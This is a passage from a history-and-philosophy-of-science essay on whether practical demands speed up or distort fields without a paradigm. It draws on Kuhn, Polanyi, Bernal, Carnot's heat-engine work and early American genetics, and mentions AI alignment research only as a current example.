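# How pressure for near-term usefulness shapes fields that do not yet have a paradigm

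## What is a field without a paradigm, and what is pressure for usefulness?

A pre-paradigmatic field is a field of research whose members share a subject but not yet a paradigm. A paradigm, in the sense introduced by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is the set of common concepts, model solutions and standards that researchers use to decide which problems to work on and what counts as solving them. Funders, employers and governments usually want practical results from a young field before it has a paradigm, and the researchers often do too. Whether these demands speed up a field or misdirect it is an old question in science policy. People who fund or do research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, now face it as well.

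Early genetics shows the gap between what outsiders want and what a young field can give. In 1902 a carnation grower named C. W. Ward first heard of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. He resolved to read up on them in case they held a fixed rule for growing "six inch carnations on four foot stems" (Paul and Kimmelman, 1988, *Mendel in America*). Biologists had not yet agreed on how widely the laws applied. Most experimenters welcomed them, but naturalists were unenthusiastic, the zoologist T. H. Morgan was a severe critic, and Liberty Hyde Bailey of Cornell, who had recommended Mendelism to his colleagues, doubted that it held generally. Even a settled law would not have helped Ward much. Breeders kept selecting plants as they had before Mendel, and what they gained at first was an explanation of why some varieties would not breed true.

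### What a paradigm does

Kuhn, who had trained as a physicist, began a year among social scientists in 1958 and was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers, yet they rarely argued about such questions. He thought this was because they had all learned their trade from the same solved problems. In this narrow sense, a paradigm is an achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Examples include Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an achievement gives those who accept it new puzzles, ways to approach them, and a standard for judging the answers.

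Kuhn called work done under a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to puzzle-solving because the solver can assume that a solution exists. Newton's theory of gravitation implied a universal constant, the strength of attraction between two unit masses, but for a century afterward nobody could build apparatus to measure it. Few people would go to such trouble unless they had a theory implying that there was a stable number to find.

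Electricity had no such theory in the early eighteenth century, and there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction was basic and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others thought the two were equally basic, and a third group thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors. They did real experiments, and most of them read each other's books, but nobody could take a common foundation for granted or say which facts mattered. Hardly any of the early compilers recorded that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed to be a mechanical effect.

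A one-sided idea, that electricity is a fluid, ended this state of affairs. Some electricians who believed it tried to bottle the fluid, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the next generation, although his theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. A first paradigm has to beat its rivals on problems that people care about, but it can be incomplete and partly wrong.

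In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn corrected one part of this picture, granting that the early schools each have a paradigm of their own. As a field matures, the kind of paradigm changes. The new one identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution, and all but guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. So "pre-paradigmatic" describes the field as a whole, and its individual researchers may still have very definite ideas.

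### How to tell that a field lacks one

The plainest sign that a field lacks a paradigm is disagreement about how to do the work, not just about results, which scientists in settled fields argue over all the time. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes Kuhn's distinction between mature science and the pre-paradigm period, which has "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". These debates define schools of thought and do not end in agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that forecasters predicting when AI will match people across most tasks lack shared standards for what counts as evidence or what the right questions are. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note by the research group Dovetail, describes a similar situation in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what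 people intend. Researchers there broadly agree on a cluster of problems, but not on the concepts, theories or methods for making progress on them.

Institutions are a poor guide to whether a field has a paradigm. Kuhn observed that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum had usually arrived together with a field's first paradigm. He added that this no longer held, because these institutions had acquired a prestige of their own. Today people can found a journal without sharing a paradigm.

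Sociologists have tried to measure consensus within fields quantitatively. One early index tracked how quickly citations go out of date, but later work traced its results to the growth rate of each literature. In 1983, the sociologist Stephen Cole looked at how researchers received new work and found few differences between "hard" and "soft" disciplines. The consensus he did find was in undergraduate textbooks. Judging a field by its latest conference can therefore mislead, because even physics may look unsettled there.

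Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, tell this history and then offer measures of their own. They took a 5 percent sample of articles from eight disciplines, about 168,000 titles and abstracts published between 1991 and 2011, and asked how far each discipline's language concentrates in a few words. Their consensus score is

consensus = 1 − H / log V, with H = −Σ p log p

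where p is the share of the text that a given word takes up, the sum runs over all the words, and V is the number of different words. The score is 0 if every word is equally common, and it approaches 1 as a handful of words crowd out the rest. Two further measures compare each three-year window with the next. One rises when many words come and go, which they read as rapid discovery at the edge of the discipline. The other rises when the most frequent words stay the same, which they read as a stable core.

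The natural sciences scored above the social sciences on consensus and rapid discovery, and mostly on stability too, but disciplines within each group differed. Chemistry and biology showed faster turnover than physics, and economics had a surprisingly stable core, which Evans and colleagues think may reflect the spread of econometrics, the discipline's statistical toolkit. The economics result points to a weakness in the method, because a shared tool concentrates vocabulary just as a shared theory does. A field in which everyone ran the same test on the same dataset could score well without agreeing on what the test meant. The scores also rank disciplines only against each other, with no threshold below which a field lacks a paradigm.

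Whether a field has a paradigm also depends on where one draws its boundary. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, and people often call it pre-paradigmatic. The blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, because it took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. The post concedes that the opposite verdict is reasonable if one counts interpretability as a branch of machine learning, and that the choice of parent field is subjective. This seems right, and it means that "lacks a paradigm" is a judgement of degree about a particular group of people. For the question of outside pressure, the practical test is whether the group's members could agree, without asking the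 customer, that a piece of work had succeeded.

### Research that seeks understanding and research that seeks use

Research can aim at fundamental understanding and practical use at the same time, so a line with pure science at one end and practical work at the other is a poor picture of the choice before a young field. Much of that picture goes back to Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research. His 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends, and warned that applied research drives out pure research when the two mix. The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, answered with the case of Louis Pasteur, who would belong at both ends of the line because he sought to understand disease at the most fundamental level by studying silkworms, anthrax in sheep, and spoilage in milk and wine.

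Stokes therefore asked two separate questions of any piece of research: does it seek fundamental understanding, and does it consider use?

| | Does not consider use | Considers use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Stokes gave this cell no name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

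Both answers are matters of degree, as Stokes said. He also insisted that the fourth cell is not empty, but declined to discuss it. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a conference abstract, proposes naming it after the physicist Enrico Fermi and using it for work that turns existing knowledge into something people newly want, such as the atomic bomb. Such work fits poorly in a cell for research that ignores use, but the abstract usefully distinguishes going from knowledge to a product from going, as Pasteur did, from a practical problem to new knowledge.

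Edison's work shows how research in the lower right-hand cell can miss a discovery. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum and saw the effect that now bears his name. He recorded it in his notebook and went back to work on the light bulb. Stokes, following the economist Nathan Rosenberg, suggests that if Edison had stopped to ask what the effect meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron. This example does not make Pasteur's cell the best one, and *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points out that Stokes never ranked it above the others or recommended that governments favour it.

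Applied research aims at a practical result specified in advance, while exploratory research follows open questions without such a target. Exploratory research can fall in either Bohr's or Pasteur's quadrant of this scheme, because a researcher can choose a subject for its practical importance without knowing what sort of answer would help.

### Three ways to press for usefulness

Pressure for usefulness is any demand that research produce practical benefits soon. It can influence which problems are chosen, how success is measured, or when results are due, and its effects differ in each case.

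Problem pressure looks the mildest of them. By the mid-1880s American farmers were growing so much wheat that its price had fallen, and the US Department of Agriculture wanted them to raise other crops, including fruit that the country was importing. Its officials took up hybridisation, crossing varieties to create new ones. Paul and Kimmelman argue that this policy is a large part of why American agricultural scientists were already experimenting with inheritance when other botanists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900. The glut influenced what they studied without dictating what they found.

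Under yardstick pressure, outsiders influence what counts as success. Between 1964 and 1978, the US National Cancer Institute ran programmes to study viruses as a cause of cancer, hoping to develop a vaccine. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) describes how the institute's scientist-administrators adopted management techniques from the Cold War defence industry. Projects had to meet administrative standards as well as experimental ones, and could in principle meet one set but not the other.

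Deadline pressure concerns when results are due. In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran an advertisement in the Washington Post, *Mr. Nixon*, in which its co-chairmen, Garb and Foote, asked the president for more research money and called cancer "a war we can win". The physician Otis Brawley told Retro Report, a documentary producer, that some people had predicted a solution by the 1976 bicentennial. Time's *The Politics of Cancer*, written while the cancer bill was before the Senate, described results as fast as those of the bomb project or the Moon landing as unlikely, because those programmes had drawn on principles that scientists already understood. By August 1975 an NBC reporter found "little tangible to show" for the money.

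In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Benno Schmidt, one of the cancer campaign's planners, recalls critics who thought the campaign was starting applied work before the fundamental knowledge existed. The hospital's account rejects this criticism and blames the rhetoric around the campaign. Even if that is right, people judged the science against a deadline set by public promises.

### What to ask of each case

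Stories of this sort can support almost any moral, so it helps to put the same four questions to each.

- Did demand bring data, tools, money or posts that the field would have lacked? Kuhn counted crafts such as medicine and metallurgy among the sources of facts for young sciences, so the gain need not be cash. The word "lacked" matters here, because some of the money might have come anyway.
- Did weak claims survive because they were useful? A claim can be useful to a customer, or useful for selling the field to a patron, and neither makes it true. Kuhn thought that scientists solve problems faster partly because they answer mainly to one another.
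- Were lines of work dropped that later proved necessary? Edison's notebook is a small example, visible only because other people picked the effect up.
- What comparison supports the answer? Without one, a historian knows what happened under pressure but not what the pressure changed.

The last question is the hardest to answer, as hybrid corn shows. Writers have often called it the greatest success of genetics, and hybrids do outyield the older open-pollinated varieties, whose seed farmers could save and replant. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yields much less, so farmers must buy new seed every year. This gave companies a reason to spend decades improving hybrids and no reason to improve anything else. Paul and Kimmelman report Jean-Pierre Berlan and Richard Lewontin's argument that if breeders had worked as hard on selecting open-pollinated corn, it should by now be the better crop. They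 may be right, but breeders never made that effort, and not knowing what would have happened without the pressure makes their claim as hard to test as the success story it challenges.

Pressure for usefulness can both speed up a field and distort it. The cancer virus programmes rested on the premise that viruses cause human cancer, and the hope of a vaccine kept money and laboratories tied to that premise, which looks like distortion. But Scheffler and Aviles argue that the programmes also built research infrastructure on a scale the field had lacked, and that work within them led directly to the oncogene theory, which overturned the premise by tracing cancer to genes in the body's own cells. Their article deliberately revises an older history in which the theory was a radical break with virus research, and it does not show what would have happened if nobody had wanted a vaccine. Still, the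 pattern is believable, and it resembles the story of the electric fluid. Kuhn liked Francis Bacon's remark that truth comes more readily out of error than out of confusion. A mistaken goal that gets many people to work on the same thing may do a scattered field more good than no goal at all. The harm depends on whether researchers remain free to report that the goal was mistaken.

The choice of cases also biases the answer. People remember the fields that practical demand made famous or disgraced, and forget those where funders lost interest and researchers moved on. Scientists unintentionally make this worse. Kuhn noted that after each revolution they rewrite their textbooks so that past work seems to lead directly to the present, and that the profession forgets those who cling to a losing school. The label adds another bias, because a field is easiest to call pre-paradigmatic once it has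 acquired a paradigm. The standard examples, including electricity and heredity, are therefore all fields that eventually acquired one. A fair sample would have to start from a list of young fields under pressure, compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

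## Why might practical demands help or harm a young field?

Scientists argued about practical demands on research long before Kuhn wrote about paradigms. In Britain in the late 1930s, a group of left-wing scientists wanted to organise research around public needs, and their opponents formed a society to resist them. American officials had the same argument when they planned postwar science funding. Both sides were thinking of science as a whole, so their arguments need some adjusting to apply to a field without a paradigm.

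### The case for leaving scientists alone

Vannevar Bush argued, mostly on financial grounds, that the public should pay for basic research and scientists should choose the projects. New medicines, products and weapons all depend on new knowledge, which he thought "can be obtained only through basic scientific research". In his view, companies will not pay for enough of this research because the returns come too late for their shareholders.

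Douglas and Branch (2024) point out in *The social contract for science and the value-free ideal* that Bush's argument filled a gap in the scientists' own case. Members of the Society for Freedom in Science wanted researchers to follow their curiosity, but the love of truth was a weak reason to spend large sums of taxpayers' money. Bush made the stronger argument that basic researchers would build up a stock of knowledge, industry would draw on it, and the public would get a return on its money in goods, health and military security.

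The weak point is the word "only". If practical work can also yield fundamental knowledge, a funder who asks for practical results is not necessarily relying on existing knowledge. Bush also had to explain why a country should not just rely on research published abroad. His answer, which Tufts Now (2025) quotes, was that such a country would be slow in industry and weak in trade. That may satisfy a government, but it does not help anyone decide which basic projects to fund. Bush left that decision to scientists, which works if they can agree on what good work is.

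Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and one of the society's founders, had a deeper argument, about knowledge. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi reasoned roughly as follows:

- Scientists who choose their own problems are already coordinated, because each of them adjusts to what the others have published.
- Nobody knows the end result in advance, so science can only advance step by step, and the person most competent to judge each step should choose it.
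- A central authority would replace all these judgements with its own, which is worse informed.
- Nobody can foresee the practical uses of a discovery, so usefulness cannot guide the choice either.

He illustrated the first three points with a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces in any one share will fit together. Giving everyone a full set of duplicates is hardly better. The helpers will finish much faster than one person only if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can look for the next move. If a supervisor directed every move, the group would do no better than one person.

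Polanyi recalled appearing on a BBC panel with Bertrand Russell in January 1945, where someone asked them about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein could not have planned for this use of relativity, because it also depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that physicists had yet to make. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

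Polanyi also thought that the Royal Society had tested planning and found it useless. In 1945 the body that distributed British university grants asked the society to list important subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi sat on the society's chemistry committee and found its list vague and trivial. A year later the society sent its recommendations to every university. One was to establish a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there. This is weak evidence about whether directing research works, because the society had no money to offer and no power to make universities follow its recommendations.

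The philosopher Márta Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, found two gaps in Polanyi's argument. The jigsaw comparison works only if science is coherent, so that the pieces fit together. Even then, it shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it is harmful. To argue that it is harmful, Polanyi relied on another metaphor, comparing science to a living organism that interference can easily destroy.

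The coherence problem is the serious one for young fields. Kuhn's chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* describes a jigsaw whose pieces are picked at random from two different boxes. It hardly counts as a puzzle, because it may have no solution. A field without a paradigm could be in that position without knowing it. Its members will not agree on which pieces fit, however closely they watch one another.

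Polanyi's case for scientific autonomy is strongest where a paradigm exists, because it relies on shared standards. He wanted grants to follow "scientific opinion", the judgement that forms when specialists with overlapping competence assess one another's work. They ask whether a result is plausible given what is known, and how accurate, important and surprising it is. He more or less conceded that autonomy works badly without such an opinion. Where it has no authority, he wrote, research stagnates, people build reputations on commonplace achievements, and politics and business disrupt jobs and grants. He was describing parts of the world where science was weak, but the description also fits a field whose schools reject one another's standards. Outsiders would not necessarily choose better in such a field, since they lack shared standards too and usually know less about the details.

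The relativity story also proves less than Polanyi wanted. It shows how hard it is to predict a theory's uses. Someone who starts from a practical problem and asks what nobody yet understands about it does not need to make that prediction. They do need to guess that they can solve the problem with the tools they have or can build, and they may well guess wrong. But that is a different mistake from misjudging a theory's uses, and the relativity story is not evidence for it.

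Polanyi's target was narrower than his slogans suggest. He accepted that scientists would work on public tasks in an emergency, and he left the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. Fehér notes that he was attacking deliberate direction by the state, and that commerce or war can influence science in more diffuse ways. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's warnings about economic influence deserve to be taken seriously but his main conclusions should be more moderate. That seems fair, since an argument against a central planner does not automatically apply to a funder who offers grants for work on malaria and leaves the method open.

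### The case for direction

J. D. Bernal, a Marxist physicist, was the advocate of planned science whom Polanyi most wanted to refute. In *The Social Function of Science* (1938), Bernal argued that science owes its origin and much of its character to the needs of material construction, and that its final test is practical. He believed that the technical means to end hunger and most disease already existed, and that both persisted because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought a well-funded search for causes might end even evils that looked incurable. He concluded that scientists should consciously work together to meet human needs.

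Bernal was not asking for officials to assign experiments. He wrote that scientists cooperate willingly and that "not orders, but advice" governs what they do. He also expected science to go on producing radical changes that nobody could predict. On both points he was surprisingly close to Polanyi. Douglas and Branch similarly read the book Bernal published the following year as arguing that bureaucrats could not strictly plan research, but that research agendas should take public needs into account. Bernal's real disagreement with Polanyi was over problem pressure, which Bernal welcomed and Polanyi rejected.

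Bernal's side could appeal to history. At a 1931 congress in London, Soviet delegates argued that Isaac Newton's thought had depended on the main technical problems of his day, which The Spectator (1931) listed as navigation, ballistics and metallurgy. The American sociologist Robert Merton, who was not a Marxist, made a similar claim. Fehér cites his study of how military and commercial problems helped the development of Newton's theory of gravitation.

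Even if that is right, it is not enough to justify planning research, because a practical problem can draw a scientist's attention without anyone managing the work. Navigators wanted to know their position at sea, but they did not tell Newton what form a law of gravitation should take or when to produce it.

A worse difficulty is that people can know what they need without knowing which piece of knowledge is missing. Bernal assumed that a serious effort to find the causes of a disease would find them. Kuhn, writing a decade before the American campaign against cancer, gave a cure for it as an example of a pressing problem that may not be a puzzle at all. If the necessary concepts do not exist yet, more money and closer coordination may only enlarge a search in the wrong place.

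The Soviet example encouraged British supporters of planning but later counted against them. Fehér thinks their picture of it rested largely on ignorance, and Polanyi pointed out that the Soviet state had suppressed research in genetics for twenty-five years. But forbidding a scientific conclusion goes well beyond asking scientists to help improve harvests.

A more modest argument for direction, which doesn't depend on planning, is that contact with practice gives a young field facts, tools and tests it would otherwise lack. Tests may matter most, because schools that reject one another's arguments can still agree on whether a machine runs or a patient recovers. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson have used AI research to challenge the autonomy argument on similar grounds.

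Tests can be a problem for a young field because it may not know what its measurements mean. Eighteenth-century electricians measured electrical attraction with pan balances, and *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* describes the results as neither consistent nor simple. The results were of no use at the time. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb later got a clear result because he already had a theory to guide the design of his apparatus. A prize for the best pan-balance reading would presumably have made electricians better at using pan balances without helping them understand electrical attraction.

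### What Carnot took from the steam engine

The study of heat engines by Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, is probably the best example of a practical problem leading to a fundamental theory. James Watt patented the separate condenser, a major improvement to the steam engine, in 1769. Engineers kept improving the engine for the next half century without a general theory of how heat produces work. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* (1824), Carnot asked two questions that mattered to anyone buying coal: whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether some other substance would do better than steam.

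He answered them by leaving out nearly all of an engine's mechanical details. He kept a hot body, a cold body, and a substance that expands and contracts as it carries heat from one to the other. Like many physicists of the time, he thought heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. He believed caloric does work as it passes from hot to cold, much as falling water turns a mill wheel. Heat that flows directly from a hot body to a colder one could have done work but doesn't, so the ideal engine would avoid all such flows. That engine could also run in reverse, using work to carry the heat back from the cold body to the hot one.

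In Carnot's central argument, an engine that got more work than the ideal one from the same heat, between the same two temperatures, could drive the ideal engine in reverse. The ideal engine would put all the heat back where it came from using only part of that work, so the pair could repeat the cycle forever with work left over each time. Carnot took such perpetual motion to be impossible. So no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one, and the limit does not depend on the working substance.

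Later physicists gave up caloric and repaired the argument to allow for heat turning into work. They could then write the limit as a formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where efficiency is the share of the heat taken in that becomes work, and both temperatures count from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), it comes to 1 − 293/373, or about 21 percent. An engineer who knows this will try to raise the boiler's temperature and will stop looking for a miraculous fluid. A physicist gets something bigger out of it. Museo Galileo's *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu* credits the book with the first formulation of what became the second law of thermodynamics.

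So Bush was wrong about "only". Carnot got his questions from practice, along with a device in which he could compare heat with work. Practice also gave him a good measure, because the ratio that determined a mine owner's coal bill was close to the one the theory needed. That was lucky, since customers do not always care about the quantity that turns out to be fundamental.

The example supports Bernal much less. As far as anyone knows, nobody commissioned the book or set Carnot a deadline, and its first readers did not find it especially useful. Wikipedia's *Nicolas Léonard Sadi Carnot* notes that it attracted little attention while he was alive. In Stokes's scheme, the book counts as use-inspired basic research, like Pasteur's work. It is also a famous success, chosen because it worked. Many engineers faced the same problem between 1769 and 1824, and most produced better engines but no theory.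 A practical problem can evidently lead to fundamental understanding, but we cannot tell from Carnot's case how often it does.

### Kuhn on crafts and insulation

Kuhn made one remark that seems to favour contact with practice and another that seems to favour distance from it. The first is that crafts supply young sciences with facts. He adds in his chapter *The Route to Normal Science* that nobody would come across some of these facts by casual observation, which is one reason technology has often been vital to the emergence of new sciences.

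But Kuhn did not think facts were enough. The natural histories that followers of Francis Bacon compiled in the seventeenth century put heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, beside the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for any theory of the time. They also included reports that nobody has been able to confirm. Kuhn called the result "a morass". Facts gathered with so little guidance only occasionally suggested a first paradigm, as they did in ancient statics and geometrical optics.

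Kuhn's other remark is about mature fields, which he thought moved quickly partly because of their "unparalleled insulation" from the demands of outsiders and everyday life. Physicists answer mainly to one another and can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Engineers and many doctors have to take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not the tools exist. Kuhn thought many social scientists were in a similar position, since they tend to justify studying racial discrimination or the business cycle by the importance of a solution. He asked which group one would expect to solve problems faster, clearly meaning the natural scientists.

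Taken literally, the two remarks do not conflict, because one is about fields before a paradigm and the other is about fields that have one. But it does not follow that young fields should stay close to practice and mature ones should keep their distance. Kuhn also wrote that socially important problems can distract scientists, and neither of his two examples was a mature field. One was seventeenth-century Baconianism, whose collections of facts he had described as a morass, and the other was some of the contemporary social sciences.

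Kuhn's remarks are easier to reconcile if we separate what a craft supplies from what a customer demands. Metalworkers gave early chemists many facts and asked for little in return. A patron who wants a cure also brings facts and money, but expects the field to work on the cure. On this reading, the supply helps a young field and the demand can hurt it, particularly if the problem is beyond the available tools. This goes a little further than anything Kuhn wrote. It also leaves funders with a difficulty, since the supply and the demand usually arrive together.

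A funder also cannot simply give a young field insulation from outside demands. Insulation works in mature sciences because the people inside share standards. If outsiders leave a divided field alone, its schools may carry on as before, each writing mainly to refute the others. Kuhn thought that evidence of progress in such a period is very hard to find except within the separate schools. A patron who asks what the money has achieved will get several incompatible answers, so he might understandably apply his own measure of success.

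### The finalization thesis

In the 1970s three German scholars, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, proposed that a science's ability to take on outside goals depends on its stage of development. They based the stages on Kuhn's account and called their theory "finalization", from the Latin *finis*, a goal or purpose.

At the exploratory stage, a field has no general theory. Researchers observe, classify and try things out, but they have no firm basis within the field for choosing what to study next, so outside goals can easily influence their choice. Without a theory, though, they can't turn a goal like "cure this disease" into answerable questions. They therefore work largely by trial and error and may find a remedy without learning why it works.

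Once a field has a paradigm, researchers find their problems in the unfinished parts of its theory. An outside goal is then likely to compete with those problems. Funding can speed up or slow down the work, but attempts to change its direction will either fail or delay the theory. Polanyi's advice against steering science from outside therefore suits this stage best.

At the last stage the basic theory is "closed", meaning that it is stable and more or less complete, and small changes will no longer improve it. It can still be extended in many ways, and purposes from outside the field can determine which extensions scientists develop next and guide the construction of new theory. This goes beyond ordinary application, in which engineers use a finished theory as it stands. In fluid dynamics, for example, physicists had the general equations of flow in the nineteenth century but could not use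 them to work out the drag on a wing. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of the thin layer of fluid next to a surface made such calculations possible, and aircraft designers had good reason to want it developed further.

This suggests a policy of directing mature sciences towards social goals and leaving a science alone while it is building its basic theory. The thesis set off a "lively and often bitter debate" in Germany between 1976 and 1982, according to the publisher of the reissued collection *Finalization in Science* (2011).

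Critics doubted that the three had shown any interesting sense in which a theory is ever complete. Without complete, or closed, theories, their scheme has no final stage. It is also unclear how a funder could recognise a closed theory at the time. If the sign is that outside goals guide the field successfully, the thesis is true by definition and cannot help a funder decide when to set such goals.

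Carnot is also an awkward case for the stage account. In 1824 there was no mature theory of heat and work, and the existing theory assumed a fluid that does not exist. On this account, the field was still in its exploratory stage, so the demand for better engines should have produced little beyond better engines. Defenders could reasonably reply that Carnot drew on mature mechanics, including its ban on perpetual motion. But almost any young field can borrow something mature from a neighbour, so this reply blurs the boundary between the stages.

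### Predictions that the cases can test

Almost everyone accepts that practice can supply a young field with facts, so a case where it did so does not favour any of these views over the others. They differ on what happens once the field has those facts.

| View | Expected result of practical demands on a field without a paradigm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Researchers leave promising problems for fundable ones, and the main advances come from people who ignored the demand | The first paradigm comes out of work on the patron's problem, under the patron's direction |
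| Direction | The field advances sooner than similar fields that nobody pressed, thanks to its problems, tools and tests | Money and tools arrive, but the basic disagreements last just as long |
| Crafts first, insulation later | Facts from practice help, while urgent problems beyond the available tools become a distraction | Urgent demands repeatedly produce shared concepts even where the tools were missing |
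| Finalization | Remedies may appear without explanations, and outside goals guide theory well only once the basic theory is mature | Outside goals regularly guide the construction of a field's first theory |

How the table applies depends on the type of pressure. Polanyi's argument is weakest against pressure to solve a particular problem when researchers can choose the method, as Carnot's case suggests, and much stronger against letting an outsider decide which answers count. Kuhn's point about missing tools applies most directly to deadlines. A field may therefore gain from one demand and lose from another in the same decade, which a single verdict on its history would obscure.

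Any case is probably most informative when the patron's problem and the field's own puzzles require different work. For example, a breeder may want a better crop while the experimenter has noticed an odd ratio in plants that nobody would buy. If researchers can study the ratio and keep their posts, practical demand has done the field little harm, whatever the patron originally wanted.

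## Did breeders' demands speed up early genetics?

Genetics had its own odd ratio, three to one. In the 1850s and 1860s Gregor Mendel, a monk and schoolteacher in Brno, crossed tall peas with short ones and got only tall plants. When those hybrids reproduced, about a quarter of their offspring were short again. Mendel supposed that each plant has two factors for height, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two at random. If T stands for the tall factor and t for the short one, two Tt hybrids have offspring in the proportions

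1 TT : 2 Tt : 1 tt

One T is enough to make a plant tall, so three plants in four are tall. Mendel called T dominant and t recessive. He also found that different traits sort independently, so a breeder who follows two traits at once gets a 3:1 ratio for each, and the four combinations appear in a 9:3:3:1 ratio.

Three botanists drew attention to Mendel's neglected paper in 1900, but the paper did not immediately give the study of heredity a paradigm. Nobody knew what Mendel's hereditary factors were. Allen (2004), in *Mendelian Genetics and Postgenomics*, points out that biologists had already seen several theories of heredity based on imaginary particles, including Darwin's, and some biologists thought Mendel's was another. Nobody knew how widely Mendel's laws held either, since many traits vary smoothly instead of coming in two kinds.

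Biologists also quarrelled over method. William Bateson, who led the British Mendelians, crossed plants and animals and counted the kinds of offspring. The biometricians, among them the Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, measured variation across whole populations and analysed it statistically. Weldon objected above all to Bateson's idea of dominance. In *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, a review of a historian's book on the quarrel, Endersby explains the objection with eye colour. Eyes come in many shades, and few if any of them depend on a single pair of factors, although textbooks used to teach that brown is dominant over blue. Weldon thought that a factor's effect varied with the other factors present, the organism's ancestry and its surroundings.

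T. H. Morgan's group at Columbia University settled much of this between 1911 and 1925 by breeding fruit flies. They showed that the factors, by then called genes, behave as if arranged in a line along the chromosomes, the threads visible in dividing cells. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, which explained many exceptions to Mendel's independent sorting. Morgan and his colleagues published their theory as a book in 1915, so genetics was a field without a paradigm, which outside demand could have helped or hurt, from roughly 1900 to 1915.

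### Why American farm scientists were ready for Mendel

In the United States, the Department of Agriculture had already put people to work crossing plants in response to the wheat glut. By 1898 one of its divisions had reported more than 20,000 crosses of raisin grapes. The state experiment stations, public research farms mostly attached to agricultural colleges, took up the technique too. Paul and Kimmelman report that of the thirty-eight stations that answered a questionnaire the department sent in 1890, twenty were already crossing plants, compared with seven two years earlier.

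In one question, the department asked the stations whether they were hybridising plants to gain "better knowledge of the laws that underlie these processes". The officials obviously hoped for a yes, so the replies may make the stations' work look more scientific than it was. But the question also shows that the department wanted to establish farm research as a proper science as well as produce saleable fruit, and hybridisation suited both purposes.

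When Bateson came to New York in 1902 for an international conference on plant breeding, he met people who had been crossing plants for years without a theory to explain the results. Eleven of the seventy-five participants worked for the U.S. Department of Agriculture, and many more worked for agricultural colleges and experiment stations. Some participants, like the carnation grower Ward, had never heard of Mendel before the conference. Bateson wrote to his wife that it had been "Mendel, Mendel all the way". In his lecture he hesitated to say that breeders could use Mendel's laws yet, but he predicted that before long they would work much as chemists do, making what they wanted instead of relying on chance.

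The following year Willet Hays, the director of Minnesota's station, helped found the American Breeders Association. It brought together seed sellers, stock breeders, officials and biologists, some of whom hoped to improve people as well as crops and livestock. In his opening speech Hays proposed that commercial breeders would help find money for research on heredity if scientists came up with faster ways to improve plants and animals. Department officials gave seventeen of the forty-five papers at the association's first two meetings, including most of the papers mainly about Mendelism.

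Experimenters at elite colleges who had no interest in crops shared this enthusiasm, so farm work does not explain all of it. But the farm institutions added many people who had land, plants and a salary for doing crosses, at a time when a university zoologist might have had a few cages.

### Did the Adams Act protect original research?

The experiment stations ran largely on federal money. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for a station. Schweikhardt's *The Role of Nonmonetary Values in Induced Institutional Innovation* (1984) traces the act to a compromise between groups with different aims. Many farmers doubted that science could help them. One told a Wisconsin meeting in 1882 that he wanted science brought down from the skies and hitched to the plough. Some agricultural scientists wanted independent stations, free from teaching duties and farmers' requests. College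 heads wanted the stations for their colleges, partly because a useful station would make a college popular with farmers. The college heads mostly got their way. Senators who distrusted federal power then defeated a proposal to let the Commissioner of Agriculture direct 15 percent of the money.

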